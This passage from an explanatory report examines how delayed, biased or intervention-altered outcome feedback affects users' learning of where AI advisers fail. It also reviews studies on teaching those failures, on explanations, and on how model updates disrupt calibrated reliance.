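The experiment is one of the few with both AI advice and delayed results, but it can't show how much harm the delay did. All 26 players got their final scores at the end of each game, so there was no comparison group with immediate results. The players also got some information earlier, from a scoreboard that showed the running score during play. A better test would give everyone the same AI and the same cases, and vary only when they learn whether each recommendation was right.

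Delay causes extra mistakes even when a user forgets nothing and gets a separate result for every recommendation. If the readmission doctor sees ten patients per working day, she will have seen about 210 more by the time the first patient's 30 days are over. In the earlier example, she needed outcomes for about 50 patients before she had reason to decide type A cases herself, and relying on the classifier until then led to about one extra mistake. While waiting for those outcomes, she would see another 42 type A patients, and relying on the classifier for them would lead to about four more.

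The first results can also mislead the doctor, because some kinds of result take longer to arrive than others. Suppose the classifier rates 100 patients as low-risk and is correct for 90 of them. The other ten return to hospital at an even rate over the 30 days. After 15 days, five patients have returned, and nobody else's result is final. If she counts only the known results, the classifier has been wrong five times out of five.

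The bias is reversed for patients the classifier rates as high-risk, because a readmission confirms the warning early, while a patient who stays well refutes it only after 30 days. In both groups, doctors learn of readmissions first, so the classifier will seem to underestimate risk. The doctor can avoid this by waiting until each patient's 30 days are over before counting the result, even if the patient returns on the second day.

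### What comes back to users in practice

Outside experiments, users often face several of these problems at once. The table gives typical examples, though workplaces differ.

| User | What may come back | When | Who finds out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist using an AI to read a scan | A biopsy result, a later scan or a colleague's opinion | Days to years | Often the doctor treating the patient |
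| Hotline worker screening reports of child neglect | An investigator's findings, another report or a child's removal from home | Weeks to years | Often the investigator |
| Person asking a chatbot for diet or career advice | A change in health or a job offer, with many possible causes | Months to years | The user |
| Person asking a chatbot a factual question | Nothing, unless she looks up the answer | Minutes, if she checks | The user |

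A radiologist may learn promptly and fairly reliably whether the AI was right when a patient has a biopsy. For many other scans, the only check is another radiologist's opinion, which may be wrong. Suppose the AI reads 95% of scans correctly and the colleague reads 90% correctly, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 14 of every 100 scans. If the radiologist treats her colleague's opinion as the truth, she will count all 14 as AI errors, even though the AI was right on nine or ten of them.

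A user who checks the AI against a second opinion can come to believe in a failure region that doesn't exist. If radiologists often miss small fractures and the AI finds them, a user who trusts the radiologists will conclude that the AI raises false alarms about small fractures. Measuring the AI's accuracy on a larger collection of scans won't correct her if radiologists also labeled those scans. If the AI learned from labels with the same mistakes, it may miss small fractures too, and this real failure region can look like a strength because the radiologists agree with the AI.

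In child welfare, the outcome may not even show whether the worker made the right decision. Suppose a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator using a tool's estimate of how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. At ten reports a day, she will have handled about 5,000 by the time the first two-year results are complete. She may never learn those results, because other people take over once an investigation starts.

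If the child stays at home, the tool's high score may have been wrong, but the worker may still have been right to send someone. The child could have been in danger that week, and the family could have received help. Judging the tool by whether each investigation seemed worthwhile is useful, but the worker won't learn from it how accurate the two-year predictions are. She therefore needs to decide what counts as a failure before she can learn where the tool fails.

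Everyday chatbot users are usually the first to see how things turn out for them, but they often asked because they didn't know the answer. Jones and colleagues point out that this lack of knowledge makes it hard for them to detect errors. The results of financial, dietary and career advice take a long time to appear and usually have other causes too.

A person who uses a chatbot for many purposes will mostly know about the mistakes that are easy to discover. Suppose she uses it equally often for code, where it is wrong 10% of the time, and for nutrition, where it is wrong 30% of the time. If she discovers 90% of the code errors but only 5% of the nutrition errors, she will know of six times as many errors in code, and may trust the chatbot more on nutrition. She can avoid this by comparing the errors she finds with the number of answers she has checked, and treating the accuracy of unchecked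 answers as unknown.

Experiments on AI advice rarely reproduce these conditions. Jones and colleagues showed participants either the correct answer immediately or nothing, and their experiment ended after five conversations. Steven Shaw told Dolan (2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*) that the puzzle experiments were a clean demonstration rather than a complete map of how people use AI. He and Nave plan field studies in settings such as medicine, law and education.

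### When acting on a warning changes the outcome

Some outcomes are misleading even when they are prompt, accurate and complete. If a doctor acts on a warning and prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. Unlike with a biopsy that never takes place, the doctor sees an outcome, but her own action has changed it.

Suppose the readmission classifier rates 100 patients as high-risk, and 60 of them would return to hospital without help. The doctor enrols all 100 in the outpatient programme, which prevents half of those readmissions. She then sees 30 patients return and 70 stay well. If she counts the 70 as errors, she will think the classifier was right about 30% of these patients, when it was right about 60%. The more readmissions the programme prevents, the less accurate the classifier will seem to her. If it prevented two thirds of them, she would think the classifier was right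 about only 20%.

If she no longer trusts the warnings and stops offering places, the next 100 patients will include about 60 who return. The classifier will look twice as accurate, although it hasn't changed. She may then start acting on its warnings again, which will lower its apparent accuracy.

The programme can also lead the doctor to see a failure region where there is none. Suppose 60% of the patients the classifier flags as high-risk would be readmitted without the programme, whether they have heart disease or lung disease. The programme prevents two thirds of the heart patients' readmissions but only a sixth of the lung patients', so among those who get places, 20% of the heart patients and 50% of the lung patients return. The doctor may conclude that the classifier fails on heart patients and stop acting on its warnings about them, even though they benefit more from the programme.

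If she knows how well the programme works, she can correct for it:

accuracy of the warnings = share of patients who return / (1 − share of readmissions prevented)

For the heart patients this gives 0.20 / (1 − 2/3), or 60%, and for the lung patients 0.50 / (1 − 1/6), also 60%. But she needs a separate estimate of the programme's effect for each kind of patient, because if she used a single average for both, she would still see a false difference between them.

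A comparison with similar patients who didn't get a place can provide that estimate. If the programme has too few places for all the high-risk patients, allocating places by lottery would show how many patients return without help. A comparison with patients who missed out because the programme was full is less reliable, since doctors may have saved the last places for the sickest. If missing treatment could be dangerous, a lottery may be unacceptable, and the accuracy of the warnings may remain uncertain.

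Acting on a prediction can also help it come true. Suppose two families have the same problems, but the child welfare tool gives one a high score and the other a low score. The hotline worker sends an investigator to both. If the investigator knows the scores, she may visit the high-scoring family more often and look harder for signs of neglect. Say this gives her a 30% chance of finding grounds to remove the child, instead of 20%. Over many such pairs, the tool will seem to have identified the more dangerous homes, although the risks were equal. The test would be fairer if the investigator didn't know the scores.

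## Teaching users the failures and updating the AI

An AI's developer has usually tested it on many cases with known answers. The developer can use those cases to show users where the AI fails before they start to rely on it, so they don't have to discover its failures one outcome at a time. After an update, what users have learned about the AI's failures may no longer be true, whether they were taught it or learned it from experience.

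### Practice cases that show the failures

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes a short course in which people work through a few cases picked by an algorithm. The algorithm predicts what a user will learn from each case, based on the assumption that she compares every new case with the practice cases she remembers. If some are similar enough, she does what would have worked in those, giving more weight to the most similar. If none are, she falls back on an old habit, such as using the AI whenever she feels unsure. Each practice case therefore covers a region of similar cases, and these regions vary in size.

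The algorithm starts with an empty course and predicts how many mistakes the user and the AI would make together on the developer's test cases. It tries every possible practice case with every possible region size and adds the one that would prevent the most mistakes. It repeats this until the course is full. Because it counts joint mistakes, it won't teach the user to override the AI in a failure region where the user would do even worse.

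In the strictest version, every case in a region must have the same best choice, either the AI's answer or the user's. Mozannar and colleagues prove that the course here prevents at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the mistakes that the best possible course of the same length would prevent. If the best nine practice cases would reduce mistakes from 30 per 100 to 10, the algorithm's nine would reduce them to 17.4 or fewer. The guarantee covers only users who learn in the way the researchers assume.

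The algorithm also works much better when it has data on what the user is good at. In one simulation, untaught users were 16.7 percentage points less accurate than if they had always chosen correctly between themselves and the AI. Thirty practice cases reduced the gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had each user's error rates, but only to 13.5 points when it didn't.

The researchers then tried the course on people, who answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. They could write an answer to each question or press a button to let the AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. After each of nine practice questions, participants saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have used the AI. They also saw two contrasting examples and some typical words from the region, and wrote down a rule. They then answered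 15 test questions without feedback.

A comparison group practised on examples from LIME, a tool that highlights the words behind an AI's answer. Another group took no course but could read the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Each group had 50 people. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Group | All questions | Questions they answered themselves | Questions they gave to the AI |
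|---|---|---|---|
| Full course | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| LIME examples | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No course, but saw the AI's answer | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

People who took the full course were better at recognising questions they should answer themselves, but they gave the AI more questions that it got wrong than the untaught group did. The untaught group could reject an AI answer that looked wrong, even without knowing the AI's weak topics. Every group had the course, the AI's answers or both, so the experiment can't show how much the course helped compared with no help at all.

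Half of the people who took the full course wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 of the 50 who practised on the LIME examples. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians. Those with accurate rules scored 62.8, and the rest 53.5. Careful people may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly, which could explain part of this gap.

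People who had written an accurate rule still didn't always make good decisions. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they gave to the AI, although it was never wrong on the topics it was good at. Mozannar says in MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?* that participants didn't always follow their own rules, and that the researchers don't know why.

The simulated AI's failures were also unusually easy to describe. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined a leading real system for the same task and found only a few small failure regions. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) looked for such regions in a large language model's answers on two datasets, and found groups of questions that were both large enough to matter and prone to errors. Teaching people these patterns helped them anticipate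 when the model would fail. But a user who expects an error still needs a way to find the right answer, and the teaching didn't make people and model more accurate together.

### Descriptions of failures in words

A developer can also tell users where the AI fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, identified birds, or labelled satellite images. On each task, some worked alone, some had an AI's advice, and some had the advice plus descriptions of the AI's failures.

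Everyone judged 30 cases. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 in one failure region and 1 of 5 in another. When a case came from either region, people in the third group saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", so they didn't have to remember the failure region or decide whether the case belonged to it.

| Task | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone | At the start | Over the 30 cases |
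|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | About 14 points higher | Same as with advice only | Improved by about 0.6 points per case, faster than with advice only |
| Birds | About 8 points higher | Better than with advice only | Improved by about 0.3 points per case, similar to advice only |
| Satellite images | No clear difference | Better than working alone | Ended level with working alone |

Descriptions therefore seem to have sped up learning only for the reviews. For the birds and satellite images, they gave people a better start. The learning curves come from an exploratory analysis, and descriptions did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy on any task compared with the AI's advice alone.

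The gain on reviews came from ordinary reviews, apparently because participants trusted the AI more when no warning appeared. They did no better in the failure regions, although the warnings gave them enough information to correct many errors there. The AI was wrong on seven of the ten reviews with warnings. Because a review is either real or fake, participants would have been right on those seven if they had done the opposite of what the AI advised whenever a warning appeared. Following its advice would have made them right on only three.

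The bird descriptions were easier to use because people could see which two species the AI confused, and so which other answer to consider. With advice alone, people identified woodpeckers less accurately than those who had no AI. Adding the descriptions removed this disadvantage. On the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate on their own, so they had little room to improve. Stated trust in the AI was about the same with and without descriptions on all three tasks.

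### Summaries, warnings and explanations

An accuracy summary is even simpler to provide, but it shows where an AI fails only if it gives a separate figure for each kind of case. Even then, it may have little effect on what people do. When psychology students judged which way dots were moving on a screen, they were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and slightly more than half the time on hard ones. They could ask for advice from an algorithm they knew was right 70% of the time on both. Showing the students their own accuracy on each kind of display after every 80 trials had no consistent effect on how often they asked. Practising on hard displays beforehand had a clearer effect, raising requests on those displays from 30% to 40%, though always asking for advice on them would have been better still.

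A general warning that the AI makes mistakes is probably less useful than a summary. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images with simulated AI advice, and told some of them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Those people accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for people without this instruction, and benefited slightly less from correct advice.

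Many developers try to help users by explaining how an AI reached its recommendation. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared such explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Some saw which factors mattered most to the AI, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each final estimate whether the couple had wanted a second date.

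In both experiments, people moved their estimates further towards the AI's when they received outcome feedback, by just under 0.3 standard deviations. Ahn and colleagues call this movement "behavioural trust", which this report calls reliance. Explanations had smaller and less consistent effects on it. Outcome feedback also made people's final estimates more accurate, but the effect was small and was significant only in the first experiment. Explanations did not clearly improve accuracy in either experiment.

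The following figures, for people who saw no explanations, suggest that feedback made them rely on the AI more without making them more selective.

| After seeing the AI's prediction | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that got better | 57% | 57% |
| Average fall in error when they did | 31% | 43% |
| Estimates that got worse | 21% | 23% |
| Average rise in error when they did | 62% | 72% |

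People with feedback gained more when the AI was helpful and lost more when it was misleading. They did better overall because the AI was usually more accurate than they were. They judged only ten couples, after two for practice, so they had little chance to learn which couples the AI got wrong. An exploratory analysis found that they also relied on the AI less immediately after its advice had made one of their estimates worse.

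### Updates that bring new errors

Once a user knows where an AI fails, an update can do harm even if it makes the AI more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how well an update fits what users have learned. The compatibility of an update is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

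The classifier from earlier is wrong for all 100 young patients with low blood pressure and right for the other 900. The doctor has learned this, so she accepts its advice on the 900 and examines the 100 closely, which always gives her the right answer. The developer then releases one of two updates, each of which halves the number of errors.

| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
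|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Patients it is wrong about | 100 young patients with low blood pressure | 50 of the same patients | 50 of the 200 elderly patients |
| Compatibility | – | 900/900 = 100% | 850/900 = 94% |
| Unnecessary examinations | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions by the doctor | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If the doctor doesn't change her habits, the incompatible update increases her wrong decisions from 0 to 50, even though the AI makes half as many errors as before. The update's compatibility of 94% is the lowest possible for these accuracies, because a version with only 50 errors can get wrong at most 50 of the cases the old version got right. A compatibility score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of both versions.

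An update's new errors matter only where the user relied on the AI. A workshop version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), calls an update "locally compatible" with a user if it is still right in every case where she trusted the AI and the old version was right. If the doctor had always examined elderly patients closely, the incompatible update would have caused no wrong decisions.

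Bansal and colleagues used the assembly-line game to study how people cope with updates. Players worked with Marvin for 150 rounds, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. After a compatible update, Marvin might fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. After an incompatible one, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Compared with players whose Marvin never changed, players earned more after a compatible update but less after an incompatible one, because they had to learn where Marvin now failed.

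The rewards in the game made an incompatible update especially costly. A player who knew exactly when Marvin failed earned an average of 3.2 cents per round before the update and could earn 3.4 cents afterwards. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update could earn her at most 15 cents more, while accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents. With more rounds or a smaller penalty, players might have gained more from the update than they lost, once they had learned the new rule.

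Developers can also make incompatible updates without intending to. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions performed better on every task, but their average compatibility with the earlier ones was 40% to 76%. Most real updates probably involve a smaller change in training data, so these figures may exaggerate the problem.

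Developers can reduce it by changing what they penalise during training:

total penalty = usual penalty + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. With λ = 1, an error on a case the old version got right counts twice. In the tests, developers could make an update somewhat more compatible while losing little accuracy, but making it highly compatible sometimes reduced accuracy much more. Developers can instead train the new version to imitate the old one, but it may then copy the old version's mistakes.

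### Changes that users miss

The doctor can adapt to an update only if she notices that the AI has changed. In the image experiment by Peters and Scharlau, the simulated AI's accuracy was 90% for three blocks of 24 images, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and then returned to 90%. People's ratings of trust and distrust barely changed after the 75% block, and changed clearly only after the 60% and 45% blocks.

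This slow reaction isn't surprising if people had to rely on their own judgement to spot the AI's errors, and Peters and Scharlau mention no feedback on the advised images. On their own, participants performed about as well as someone who is right 68% of the time. If such a person's errors are independent of the AI's, she would disagree with it on about 8.5 of 24 images when it is 90% accurate and 9.8 when it is 75% accurate, a difference she would hardly notice. When it is 45% accurate, she would disagree on 12.4.

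The paper's abstract states that trust rose and distrust fell after the AI got worse, but its results, discussion and conclusion state the opposite. The signs in its regression tables are also hard to reconcile with the text. A fall in trust is more plausible, but the timing of the change is clearer than its direction. When the AI recovered, people performed as well with its advice as they had before it got worse, but their trust ratings did not return to their earlier level.

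After a long record, an ideal learner who assumes that the AI never changes can also miss a decline. Suppose a user expected 95% accuracy with S = 10, and has since seen 190 correct recommendations out of 200. An unannounced update then reduces the AI's accuracy to 70%, and 14 of the next 20 recommendations are right. Her estimate falls only to 93%. If she had known about the update and given her old belief the weight of ten cases again, her estimate would have fallen to 78%.

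Users often lack the information they need to do this. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health, points out that they typically have no record of what an update changed and no way to decline it. Some users notice changes themselves. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using, and found that ratings rose and fell from release to release. Reviewers often compared the new version with earlier ones. But they complained about things like content filters, advertisements and worse memory, which are easier to notice than a new kind of wrong answer.

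People who know they are using a new model may start exploring again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with the old model, they had settled into similar ways of phrasing their requests. With the new one, their phrasing varied about as much as a typical new user's. Varied phrasing could help them discover new strengths and weaknesses, but the study measured how they wrote, so it doesn't show whether they learned when GPT-4 was likely to be wrong.

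### Learning time and release dates

Updating a large language model can make it better or worse at a task. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five updates to models that marked essays, and all five changed how severely the model marked. The agreement score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, where 1 is perfect, rose by about 0.04 from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by about 0.11 from 4.5 to 4.6. A teacher who had learned how far to trust one version's marks would have had to check again with the next version.

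Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and Sonnet 4.6 about 20 weeks later, in mid-February 2026. A professional who handled ten cases per working day would have seen about 1,000 outcomes in that time, if she got every result immediately. With the classifier that is wrong for 30% of type A patients and 5% of type B, she would need about 100 outcomes, or two weeks, to be almost sure which type it gets wrong more often. With a classifier that made a tenth as many errors, she would need about 1,000, so she would finish learning just as the next version came out. Someone who checked two answers per working day would see about 200 outcomes between releases, which is enough for the first classifier but far too few for the second.

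A user doesn't have to relearn the AI's failures from scratch after each update if she keeps some old cases with known answers and runs them through every new version. *LLM Judges as Raters* similarly used fixed test prompts, which revealed within hours that the provider had restricted the study's access to Sonnet 4.

The doctor should test an update on every kind of case where she relies on the AI. If she tests the incompatible update on 20 randomly chosen patients for whom the old version was right, there is a 32% chance that the new version gets all 20 right and she notices nothing. That chance falls to 0.3% if she tests it on 20 elderly patients instead.
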